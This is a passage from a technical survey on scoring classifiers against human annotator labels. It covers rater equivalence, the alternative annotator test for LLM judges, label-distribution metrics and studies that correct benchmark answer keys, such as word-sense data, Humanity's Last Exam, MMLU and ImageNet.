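Resnick and colleagues choose a scoring method based on two properties of the task. *Objectivity* is whether each item has a correct answer regardless of what people think. *Equanimity* is whether an error does the same harm on a borderline item as on an obvious one.

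| Objective answer? | Errors equally bad on clear and borderline items? | How to score the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Against one annotator at a time, then average |
| Yes | No | The same, as a practical approximation |
| Yes | Yes | Against the correct answers; if nobody can obtain them, no panel size has a theoretical justification |

Whether it matters how many annotators would choose a label can depend on who is asking. A missed tumour harms the patient equally however many radiologists would have spotted it, but the hospital may be in more legal trouble if 90% of them would have. In content moderation, a platform may hold that its policy settles every case, or it may treat a comment as more dehumanising the more people see it that way.

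Individual labels suit the middle row because a mistake on an item that nearly all annotators agree about lowers the score more than a mistake on one they disagree about. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that errors could be weighted in other ways, but prefer this one because a team can measure it directly from the labels.

Even when an objective answer exists, users may not regard all errors as equal. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, took sentences from people's descriptions of a jacket or a laptop they wanted to buy, so the correct category was known. In an experiment with 225 people, three groups saw the same 30 sentences, each with a category supposedly chosen by a classifier. In every group 8 categories were wrong, so the accuracy was 73%. Participants estimated the accuracy at 66% when the errors were on easy sentences, such as one about pockets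 and a hood, 73% when they were on difficult sentences, and 78% when they were on sentences that fitted both products equally well.

Participants often accepted the given category when they were unsure, so they probably overlooked some of the errors. That matters if the aim is to satisfy users. But an unnoticed error can still do harm, so the experiment doesn't show how a hospital should count missed tumours.

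In the last row, it is best to get the correct answers, at least for a sample. Biopsies and long-term follow-up can supply them in radiology, and investigations can in fraud detection. Resnick and colleagues prove that without the correct answers, no panel size always gives the right score, because a perfect classifier scores 100% against the correct answers but less against the vote of any finite panel of fallible annotators. Larger panels don't reliably fix rankings either, as shown by the earlier example in which the vote reversed the order.

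This negative result applies when a team makes no assumptions about the errors. Dorner and Hardt could recommend collecting one label per item to rank classifiers because they made assumptions, including that annotators are right more often than not on every item. A team that accepts such assumptions can still use the corrections, bounds and label models from the earlier sections.

Resnick and colleagues think this case is uncommon in practice, since concepts are usually subjective when nobody can observe the truth. That seems too optimistic for medicine. Whether a root is diseased is a matter of fact, but most of the dental X-ray studies described earlier had only human readings of the images as their reference. A patient whose infection is missed is no better off because dentists would have missed it too.

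### Why the average should come after the scoring

Let $s_j(k)$ be the share of the relevant population who would give item $j$ the label $k$. If the classifier answers $c_j$, the share of judgments it matches over $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j(c_j)$$

A randomly chosen annotator gives the label $c_j$ with probability $s_j(c_j)$, so scoring the classifier against one random label per item gives the right result on average. With more labels per item, a team can score the classifier against each annotator separately and average the results, which reduces the random error. This average is the *single-annotator score*.

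Merging the labels by majority vote before scoring gives a different result. Suppose 60% of people would call every item in a test set positive, and a classifier always answers "positive". It matches 60% of individual judgments. Against the majority vote of three annotators it would score 65%, with 25 annotators about 85%, and with 101 about 98%. The score approaches 100% as the panel grows, even though the classifier still disagrees with 40% of people on every item.

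Voting can also change which classifier looks better. Suppose 95% of annotators would agree on the label of each of 50 clear comments, and 55% would agree on each of 50 divided ones:

| | Popular answers on clear comments | Popular answers on divided comments | Score against a very large vote | Single-annotator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 72% |
| Classifier Y | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 90% | 66% |

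Y scores 20 points higher than X against the majority vote but six points lower against individual annotators. If a share $p$ of annotators favour one of two labels, choosing it instead of the other adds $2p-1$ to the expected number of matches. That is 0.9 for a clear comment and 0.1 for a divided one, so Y loses 9 expected matches through its ten mistakes on clear comments, while X loses only 3 through its thirty on divided ones. Y would still be the better choice if the popular answers were objectively correct and all errors did equal harm, but we can't tell from the labels whether those conditions hold.

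Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, weight errors explicitly. When $n_{\text{yes}}$ annotators say yes and $n_{\text{no}}$ say no, an error costs

$$\left|\log\frac{n_{\text{yes}}+1}{n_{\text{no}}+1}\right|$$

With ten annotators, the logarithmic weight of an error is 2.40 if they were unanimous and 0.34 if they split six to four. Kang and Mussmann divide the total weight of a classifier's errors by the total weight of all the items. A classifier of toxic comments with an error rate of 5.3% had a weighted error rate of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators disagreed on. For a classifier that detected injuries in photographs of turkeys, the figures were 6.7% and 4.2%. The logarithm is one of many possible choices. It makes an error on a unanimous item count about seven times as much as one on a six-to-four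 item, while the single-annotator score would make it count five times as much.

### Rater equivalence

A single-annotator score is hard to interpret alone. In the example above, 72% may sound mediocre, but no classifier could score more than 75%. Resnick and colleagues therefore convert it into a rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel that scores as well as the classifier. The calculation has five steps:

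1. For each item, set aside one annotator's label to score against.
2. Choose $k$ of the other annotators and combine their labels into one answer.
3. Score the panel's answers against the labels set aside. Repeat this with up to 200 different splits of the annotators and average the scores.
4. Do the same for every panel size the data allow, and plot the average score against panel size. Resnick and colleagues call this the *power curve*.
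5. Score the classifier against the same set-aside labels, and find the panel size at which the curve reaches its score.

Suppose 90% of annotators would agree on every comment, and panels combine their labels by majority vote, breaking ties at random. The power curve then runs through these points:

| Panel size | Score against one further annotator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% |
| 2 | 82.0% |
| 3 | 87.8% |
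| 5 | 89.3% |
| Very large | 90.0% |

A classifier that gives the popular answer on 95% of comments scores 86%, between the scores of a two-person and a three-person panel. Its rater equivalence is about 2.7, the same as a panel with three members for 70% of the comments and two for the rest. A classifier that always gave the popular answer would score 90%, which no finite panel could match. With real data, the number of annotators limits how far the curve extends, so a team may be able to report only that a classifier's rater equivalence is, for example, at least nine.

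The result also depends on how the panel combines its labels. A poor method weakens the panel, which makes the classifier look better by comparison. This matters most when the answers are probabilities and the score is cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a panel reports the share of positive labels, a single label that is positive becomes a prediction of 100%. Resnick and colleagues instead base the prediction on other items that received the same labels. If the next label was positive on 90% of items with two positive labels and one negative, the panel predicts 90%. They prove that with enough items no other way of combining anonymous labels does better on cross-entropy.

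They applied the method to three earlier studies:

| Classifier | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia, with recalibrated probabilities | 7.63 |
| The same classifier, with its original probabilities | 4.24 |
| Reddit votes as a guide to which of two images people prefer | 2.39 |
| Credibility of news events, judged from tweets | 0.48 |

Recalibration adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match how often annotators gave each label. It nearly doubled the Wikipedia classifier's rater equivalence, but the estimates before and after are both imprecise. Adding a seventh or eighth person to a panel barely improves the panel's predictions, so a small change in the classifier's score changes its rater equivalence a lot. Wulczyn and colleagues, who built the classifier, had found that it beat groups of three people but not groups of five. They scored it against a vote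 of ten people and used a sample with extra comments from blocked users.

The news classifier sorted events into four levels of credibility. Across those levels, the share of annotators who called an event "certainly accurate" ranged only from 77.6% to 83.1%, so the classifier's output contained very little information. A team could do as well by asking one person about 48% of the events and assuming the overall average of 79.7% for the rest. This comparison is much easier to grasp than the original study's precision and recall of 50–75%.

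Most of the Reddit images had received hundreds or thousands of votes, yet the vote totals predicted people's preferences less well than a panel of three people would. If the panels had reported the simple share of votes, the same totals would have seemed to predict as well as a panel of 11.41 people.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, has a narrower purpose, which is to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. For each annotator in turn, the researchers compare the model and that person with the remaining annotators:

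1. On each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the person, and the share who agree with the model.
2. Find the proportion of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the proportion on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

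After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the model does better than one person on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model then does at least as well as the person on a proportion of 0.80 of the items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 0.85. If the person is an expert, the model has to beat 0.65, and its 0.80 is significantly higher. If the person is a crowd worker, the model has to beat 0.75, and 100 items aren't enough to show that it does. The threshold is lower for the expert because experts cost more, so the same results can justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. That may suit a team on a tight budget, but readers could easily take a pass against experts to mean that the model is as good as an expert.

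Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, two of which couldn't process images. The table gives the results when the prompts contained no worked examples:

| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support in chatbot replies to queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
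| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

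Two models also passed the summary task when the prompt included four worked examples, so the chatbot comparison was the only task that no model ever passed.

The outcomes are hard to guess from ordinary accuracy. GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of the word pairs and narrowly passed, but it matched 68% of the chatbot comparisons and failed. Annotators agreed with one another on 33% of the word pairs and 66% of the comparisons, so 38% was a relatively good score and 68% an ordinary one. The chatbot data also had only about 82 comparisons per annotator, which made it harder for any model to reach significance.

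*AltRA-Test*, which removes the requirement that the same people label every item, tested newer models on 20 datasets. When each model used its best prompting method, models passed in 95 of 201 pairings. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed with the default prompt on four datasets, including ones about hate speech and persuasion.

The alternative annotator test weights errors differently from the single-annotator score. If five annotators remain, an item on which all five agree with the person and none with the model counts as one loss for the model, and so does an item on which they split three to two in the person's favour. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for a categorical task always gives the majority's answer. Passing is therefore evidence that a model follows the common view closely enough to stand in for one annotator, but not that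 it can reproduce the range of views in the group.

### Matching the whole range of answers

A classifier that gives one answer per item can't represent a 60–40 split among annotators, whatever the scoring method. To predict how people will divide, for example to warn a moderator that a decision will be controversial, the classifier has to output a share for each label. A team can then compare the predicted shares with the annotators' actual ones.

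*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition of this kind, with fifteen teams and datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and entailment. In one task, teams predicted the share of annotators who gave each label to an item. In the other, they predicted which label each annotator had given, and the organisers scored them on the average error per annotator. Several teams predicted the individual labels first and added them up to get the shares.

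The organisers measured the distance between predicted and actual shares in two ways. For categories, they used the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the absolute differences between the shares. For ratings on a scale, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. For example, four people rated the sarcasm of one remark as 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a six-point scale. A prediction that everyone would choose 4 and a prediction that everyone would choose 6 both have a Manhattan distance of 2, the largest possible. Their Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 4.25, because 6 is further from the actual ratings. Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy, which the organisers dropped after research found that it behaves counterintuitively.

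Manhattan distance can favor an overconfident system when few people label each item. Suppose 90% of people would call a reply ironic, and five of them label it. All five will say "ironic" 59% of the time. A system that correctly predicts 90% will have an average distance of 0.24 from the observed shares, while one that predicts 100% will have a lower average of 0.20. Squared differences, as in the Brier score described earlier, don't have this problem. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses them as one of its measures. It also repeats its tests with 20 of its 100 annotators held back from training, so that a system can't do well just by learning the habits of the people whose labels are used to score it.

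Accurately predicting the share of people who choose each label doesn't always lead to good decisions. If 55% of people consider a comment abusive, a prediction of 45% is closer than one of 95%, but only the 95% prediction leads to the majority's decision. For this reason, Kang and Mussmann treat matching the distribution and choosing the right action as separate goals.

The share of annotators who chose each label can also fail to show which labels they would accept. Suppose half the annotators label a chatbot's reply "helpful" and half "unhelpful". Each may consider only the chosen label reasonable, or they may all consider both reasonable and have picked one because the form required it. The answer "helpful" would be acceptable to half the annotators in the first case and to all of them in the second. Forced-choice labels can't distinguish the two cases, however many people supply them.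 *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with letting annotators select every label they consider reasonable.

### Careless labels and the choice of annotators

One objection to scoring against individual annotators is that some labels are careless mistakes and don't express anyone's opinion. Resnick and colleagues accept this. In their proof, they assume that each label reflects the annotator's opinion, and they leave open how much careless labels affect rankings.

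Random slips, like the independent label errors discussed earlier, narrow the gap between two classifiers without changing their order. Slips in one direction are more serious because they can reverse the order. Suppose 54% of people consider a comment abusive, but 10% of annotators click "acceptable" without reading. Only about 49% of the labels will be "abusive", so a classifier that answers "acceptable" will score higher than one that answers "abusive".

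Taking a vote would remove many random slips, but it would also remove sincere minority opinions, and in the last example it would usually make "acceptable" the reference label. It is better to check for carelessness directly, with test questions or by asking people the same question twice. Disagreement deconvolution estimates each annotator's stable opinion and scores the classifier against it. According to Cabitza and colleagues, this method showed that ordinary scores often overstate how well classifiers detect toxicity and misinformation. NUTMEG can also separate careless labels from differences between groups, though it counts purely personal differences as errors.

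A second objection is that the score depends on who was asked. Suppose 80% of the annotators belong to a group that finds a remark acceptable, and the other 20% belong to a group that finds it abusive. The answer "acceptable" scores 80%, but if the two groups are equally common among the platform's users, it matches the view of only half of them. Resnick and colleagues cite research in which algorithms that did well against labels from one crowdsourcing site did worse against labels from other groups.

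This is a good reason to recruit annotators carefully, but not to prefer a vote. A large vote of the same annotators would give "acceptable" a score of 100% and hide the dissenting group. With individual labels, a team that knows which group each annotator belongs to can report a score for each group, weight the groups by their share of the users, or give more weight to the people a remark insults. The plain average counts everyone's judgment equally, which is also an ethical choice.

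Tests of whether a model can replace an annotator have the same weakness. *AltRA-Test* simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views, and a model that followed the larger group usually passed. The paper suggests running the test within each group when every group's view matters, which takes at least three annotators from each group on every item. If a group makes up a tenth of the annotators and items are assigned at random, each item would need about 30 labels to average three from that group.

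## What correcting benchmark labels has shown

Worked examples and simulations show that wrong labels can make the worse of two classifiers score higher. Researchers test how much this matters in practice by correcting the labels of a real benchmark and scoring the same classifiers again.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller corrected labels in ten widely used test sets for *Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks* (2021). They flagged items for which a trained classifier confidently predicted a different label, then had crowd workers check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, and the team estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. When scored against the corrected labels, larger networks tended to do worse than smaller ones on the originally mislabelled items, probably because they had learned more of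 the systematic mistakes in their training labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled items rose by about six percentage points.

Most of the reference labels discussed so far came from votes. Exam-style benchmarks use an answer key instead, and often a single person wrote each answer or copied it from elsewhere. A key has no split votes to show which items are doubtful, so agreement statistics and label models don't help. But a specialist can check the reasoning behind an answer, which a vote doesn't provide.

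### Word senses

Word sense disambiguation means choosing from a fixed list the sense a word has in a given sentence. For example, "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth" could mean the research or the report about it. The standard English benchmark for this task takes its senses from the lexical database WordNet. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected this benchmark in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*.

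Another team had already corrected the benchmark in 2022, leaving 4,917 items. Philippov and colleagues ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on these and selected the 363 on which at least six variants' answers differed from the label. Three professional lexicographers then separately chose a sense for each selected item. They didn't know the existing label or which answer any model had given, although the screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the models had considered plausible.

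A sense became the label if at least two lexicographers chose it. This changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The team removed the other 56 items because at least two lexicographers couldn't answer or all three disagreed. One of these items was a remark that political leaders should be "mute", meaning they should keep quiet. The only sense in WordNet was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness.

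The next table shows how the same answers to the 4,861 remaining items score against each of the three sets of labels. The last two systems are smaller programs trained specifically for this task.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.2% | 88.1% | 90.7% |
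| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH ranked first of eleven systems on the original labels and sixth on both corrected sets. The order of the three leading models also reversed between 2022 and 2026, but the differences between them are too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

Changing about 4% of the labels in 2026 widened GPT-5.5's lead over ConSeC from 7.6 points to 10.7. The lead would have grown to only about 8 points if the systems' errors had been independent of the label errors. ConSeC gained credit for 113 answers but lost it for 79 that had matched a label the lexicographers rejected, while GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost 5. ConSeC was trained on older texts labelled with WordNet senses, so it may have picked up habits that the annotators of those texts shared with those of the test set. The choice of items also favoured GPT-5.5, since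 the lexicographers saw only labels that it had disputed. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the team had chosen the items, did almost as well, with 177 gained and 17 lost.

### What coarser categories change

All three lexicographers gave the same answer on only 35.5% of the 363 disputed items, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.54. On the 307 items that kept a label, the three leading models scored between 65% and 68%. The lexicographers matched the final labels on about 80% of these items on average, but they had an advantage because they had helped decide those labels.

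Many disagreements were about very fine distinctions. In a sentence about a jury, one lexicographer took "evidence" in its legal sense and two in its everyday sense. Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, using a grouping their company had made for a learners' dictionary, and rescored the same answers. The lexicographers now agreed unanimously on 63% of the disputed items, with a kappa of 0.74, and the models' accuracy on the 307 items rose to about 87%. On the full benchmark, the leading models scored almost 99%.

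Merging categories can only raise accuracy, because answers that matched before still match. To measure the automatic part of the rise, the team merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. This raised the models' accuracy on the hard items by 9 to 10 points on average, compared with 19 to 22 for the real grouping. About half of the gain therefore came from having fewer categories, and the rest from merging senses that people and models confuse. Three public groupings, made without the company's involvement, gave lower accuracies of 78–81% on the hard items.

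The coarse score is more useful to someone who needs only the general meaning of a word. It doesn't show that the models' fine-grained answers were right, and it hides some real differences between systems, shrinking GPT-5.5's lead over ConSeC from 10.7 points to 4.8.

### Cleaner training labels and memorised test labels

Philippov and colleagues also tested whether wrong training labels had held back the older programs. They had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 labelled words in SemCor, the usual training corpus, which cost $866. Its answers differed from the original labels on 21% of them. The team then retrained three programs on the new labels without changing anything else. The table shows how many points each gained on the three versions of the test labels:

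| Program | Original test labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | +3.4 | +6.2 | +7.9 |
| ESCHER | +2.8 | +5.5 | +6.8 |
| ConSeC | +2.4 | +5.3 | +7.4 |

The last column is the least trustworthy, because GPT-5.5 relabelled the training data and also helped choose which test labels to review. But GPT-5.5 had no part in the other two sets, and the programs did better on those human labels. They should have done worse if they had merely learned GPT-5.5's quirks. Relabelling with a different model, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results.

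The gains came from words used in a sense other than the one WordNet lists first. Measured against the original and 2022 labels, accuracy on these words rose by 12 to 18 points, while accuracy on words used in their first-listed sense fell slightly. The old training labels apparently used the first-listed sense too often. The retrained programs improved less than half as much when measured against the original labels as they did against the 2026 labels.

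Correcting labels can also help show whether a model has memorised a public benchmark. A model that repeats the published labels should lose points when those labels change. GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost 5, which Philippov and colleagues take as evidence against memorisation, though not proof. This evidence is weak because the team had selected the items on which GPT-5.5 variants rejected the published label. Claude Fable 5's result is more informative because that model played no part in the selection. Neither result tests for memorisation on the 4,554 unreviewed items, where a memorised label looks the same as a correct answer.

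### Answer keys with one author

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 difficult questions contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes checking each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. The research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be incorrect or misleading.

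Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists checked each question and answer, several AI models each tried the question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where a question seemed repairable, two groups of specialists independently proposed corrections and the team's experts settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain. Some revisions affected only the published explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score.

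The first two score columns below cover the whole exam except its image questions. The last two cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
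| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points on the full exam, and the ranking stayed the same except that a tie was broken. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. The gains come from rewritten questions as well as corrected answer keys. The models had to answer the rewritten questions again, and clearer wording may have made them easier. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen's gain was no larger than most of the others'.

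Some corrections also depend on how one reads the question. One question described a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The reviewers changed this to "always", which is right in theory, but the original answer describes what can happen on real hardware.

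MMLU is an older benchmark of multiple-choice academic questions that students collected from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found that some errors arose in copying, such as an answer key that gave C where the source had B. The paper introduced MMLU-Redux, an expert review of part of the benchmark.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance looked for further errors in December 2026, as described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new.

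Correcting those keys would raise every model's score by 61/5,406, or about 1.1 points, without changing the order of the 12 models, because they all gave the same answers to those questions. A wrong key can change a ranking only if models answer the question differently. Unanimous disagreement with the key cannot detect those errors, or errors that every model repeats. It detected only 34 of 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected.

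Unanimous disagreement with the answer key is probably weaker evidence of a labeling error on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight models answered a set of very difficult medical questions. When all eight agreed, their answer differed from the key 79% of the time. Nobody has established how many of those keys are wrong, but it seems unlikely that most are.

### Images that classifiers get wrong

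Some benchmark builders keep only items that existing classifiers get wrong, so that the test stays difficult. For ImageNet-Hard, researchers kept images that the classifier CLIP got wrong in all 324 zoomed views. But a classifier can also be marked wrong because the label is incorrect.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using a recent relabelling in which people marked every noticeable object. By this standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. But among the images that all 66 of Guo's conventionally trained classifiers got wrong, the figure is 61%. These images make up 3.8% of the total, so the chance that a mislabelled image ends up among them is

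$$\frac{0.61 \times 0.038}{0.111} \approx 0.21$$

The same calculation gives 0.017 for a correctly labelled image, so keeping only these failures makes a mislabelled image about 12 times as likely to be included as a correctly labelled one.

About half of ImageNet-Hard's images come from ImageNet. Guo could match and check 5,464 of them, and 32% had no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. The effect on scores depends on how the corrections are applied. *Lenient scoring* accepts both the original label and the classes people found in the image. This raised the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. *Strict scoring* accepts only the classes people found and leaves out images with no ImageNet class in them. On the remaining images, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

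Lenient scoring cannot lower any classifier's score, because answers that match a wrong original label still count. Strict scoring changed 26% of the best classifier's errors to correct answers and 13% of its correct answers to errors. The classifier originally had more correct answers than errors, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Its original score was about right, although many individual answers had been marked wrongly.

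Guo concludes that corrections change accuracy more than rankings. Under strict scoring, classifiers in the top ten moved by at most two places, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, so about 96% of pairs of classifiers kept their order. The conclusion clearly holds for lenient scoring, but under strict scoring the best classifier's accuracy also hardly changed.

### Detecting wrong labels from the models' answers

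In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks by analysing the answers of 114 AI models. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the best of several replies, and three contain mathematics or science questions.

They used an item response model like those described earlier, but with AI models in place of annotators. Their version adds an *upper asymptote*, $d_i$, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the label of item $i$. Even a hard item should have an upper asymptote near 1 if its label is correct, because strong enough models will get it right. If the label is wrong, stronger models should match it less often than weaker ones. For example, weak models might match a wrong label half the time by guessing, while the strongest match it only 5% of the time.

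Ranking items by their estimated $d_i$ finds many wrong labels, but it can't put the most suspicious items in order, because 151 of them have estimates of almost exactly 0. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and compare how well the two versions explain the answers:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i=0) - \ell_i(d_i=1)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive difference means that the models' answers are better explained by assuming that stronger models are more likely to give answers that differ from the label. The difference was positive for 874 of the 19,164 items tested.

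Among the 200 items with the largest differences, excluding those with no clear best answer, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the labels to be wrong after considering the judgments of several strong models. The 95% therefore measures agreement with GPT-5.4's judgments, which may share the errors of the 114 models. People who reviewed the top items found that GPT-5.4 was often right but sometimes defended a label when the question had no single best answer.

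A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label, did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Land and Bikel's method also needs many models. Its precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. The method can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that strong models reject because they all give the same plausible wrong answer. It also can't assess items on which every model gives the same answer, so Land and Bikel left those out.

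Some errors in the flagged items came from automatic rules, such as treating a reply as better because it met a formatting requirement. Others came from older benchmarks that builders had reused without checking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) describes another kind of flaw, in which a correct key is applied wrongly, as when a program rejects "4.00" because the key is "4".

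Land and Bikel also checked which models agreed with the flagged labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B stood out among the six *reward models*, which score chatbot replies and are often used to train chatbots. On the benchmarks about choosing the better reply, it agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its training data, which included 40 million comparisons drawn from public datasets, may have contained the benchmark labels. Its developers may also have tuned it towards these benchmarks, or it may have learned the same superficial preferences that produced the wrong labels. The model's answers aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but they are a reason to doubt its high score on one of the benchmarks.

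### Reviewing only the disputed labels

Checking every label is expensive, so most teams review only the items on which models disagree with the label. This finds many errors for the money, but it biases the corrected score upwards. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Reviewers check every answer that doesn't match its label, and they make no mistakes:

| Label | Model's answer | Items | Matches before review | Matches after review |
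|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Correct | Wrong | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | | 1,000 | 840 | 900 |

The model is right on 870 of the 1,000 questions, so its true accuracy is 87%. Its measured accuracy is 84% before the review and 90% afterwards, so the review replaces a three-point underestimate with a three-point overestimate. The overestimate arises because nobody checked the 30 questions on which the model and the label gave the same wrong answer.

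Reviewers could detect the problem by checking a random sample of the 840 matching items. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about seven wrong labels, or 3.5%. At that rate, about 29 of the 840 matches would be undeserved, and subtracting them would bring the estimate back to 87%, with a standard error of about one point. Reviewers would still miss most of the wrong labels, but they would know how far to trust the corrected score.

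Philippov and colleagues had no such sample and acknowledge that their selection favours language models. As a partial substitute, they asked models from five families that had not helped select the items to check the unreviewed labels. All five agreed in rejecting only 16 of the 4,554 labels, which is reassuring about errors that language models can spot but is little evidence about errors that the models share with the labels.

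Reviewing the answers marked wrong for only some models is also unfair to the others. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles that ask for a word linking three clues. Reviewers read the rejected answers of a few models and added those that fitted all three clues to the key. Other models might have given different valid answers that nobody had read. There were 18,866 different rejected answers, too many to check them all, so the team also reviewed every one that had occurred at least six times and scored all the models again. Rare but valid answers may still count as wrong.

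*From Small to Large* (2026) did include a random control group in its check of a medical benchmark. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined the keys without knowing which group a question belonged to, and a second reviewer had to confirm each suspected error:

| Questions | Checked | Keys flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All 12 models missed | 107 | 65 |
| Random sample of those all 12 models solved | 60 | 0 |

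Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, apart from one tie. The auditor found no errors in the 60 control questions, which shows that it didn't flag keys indiscriminately. But that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5% among the questions that every model solved. An AI auditor is also likely to accept a wrong key that 12 other AI models accept, so specialists would be better placed to check these questions.

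Guo's study shows that AI reviewers can miss many label errors. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, checked images from ImageNet-A, another benchmark built from classifiers' failures, and both flagged 4% of them as mislabelled. A person who labelled 140 of the images without seeing the models' answers found that 10% were mislabelled. The models had jointly flagged only one of those errors.

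People miss errors too, and a team can measure how often by mixing in items whose correct labels are already known. Guo's annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels planted this way. The same annotator found wrong labels on 41% of a sample of ImageNet-Hard images that didn't come from ImageNet. Correcting for the missed errors raises the estimate to 57%, but with only 14 planted errors, the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

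## Human coding as the standard in social-science text classification

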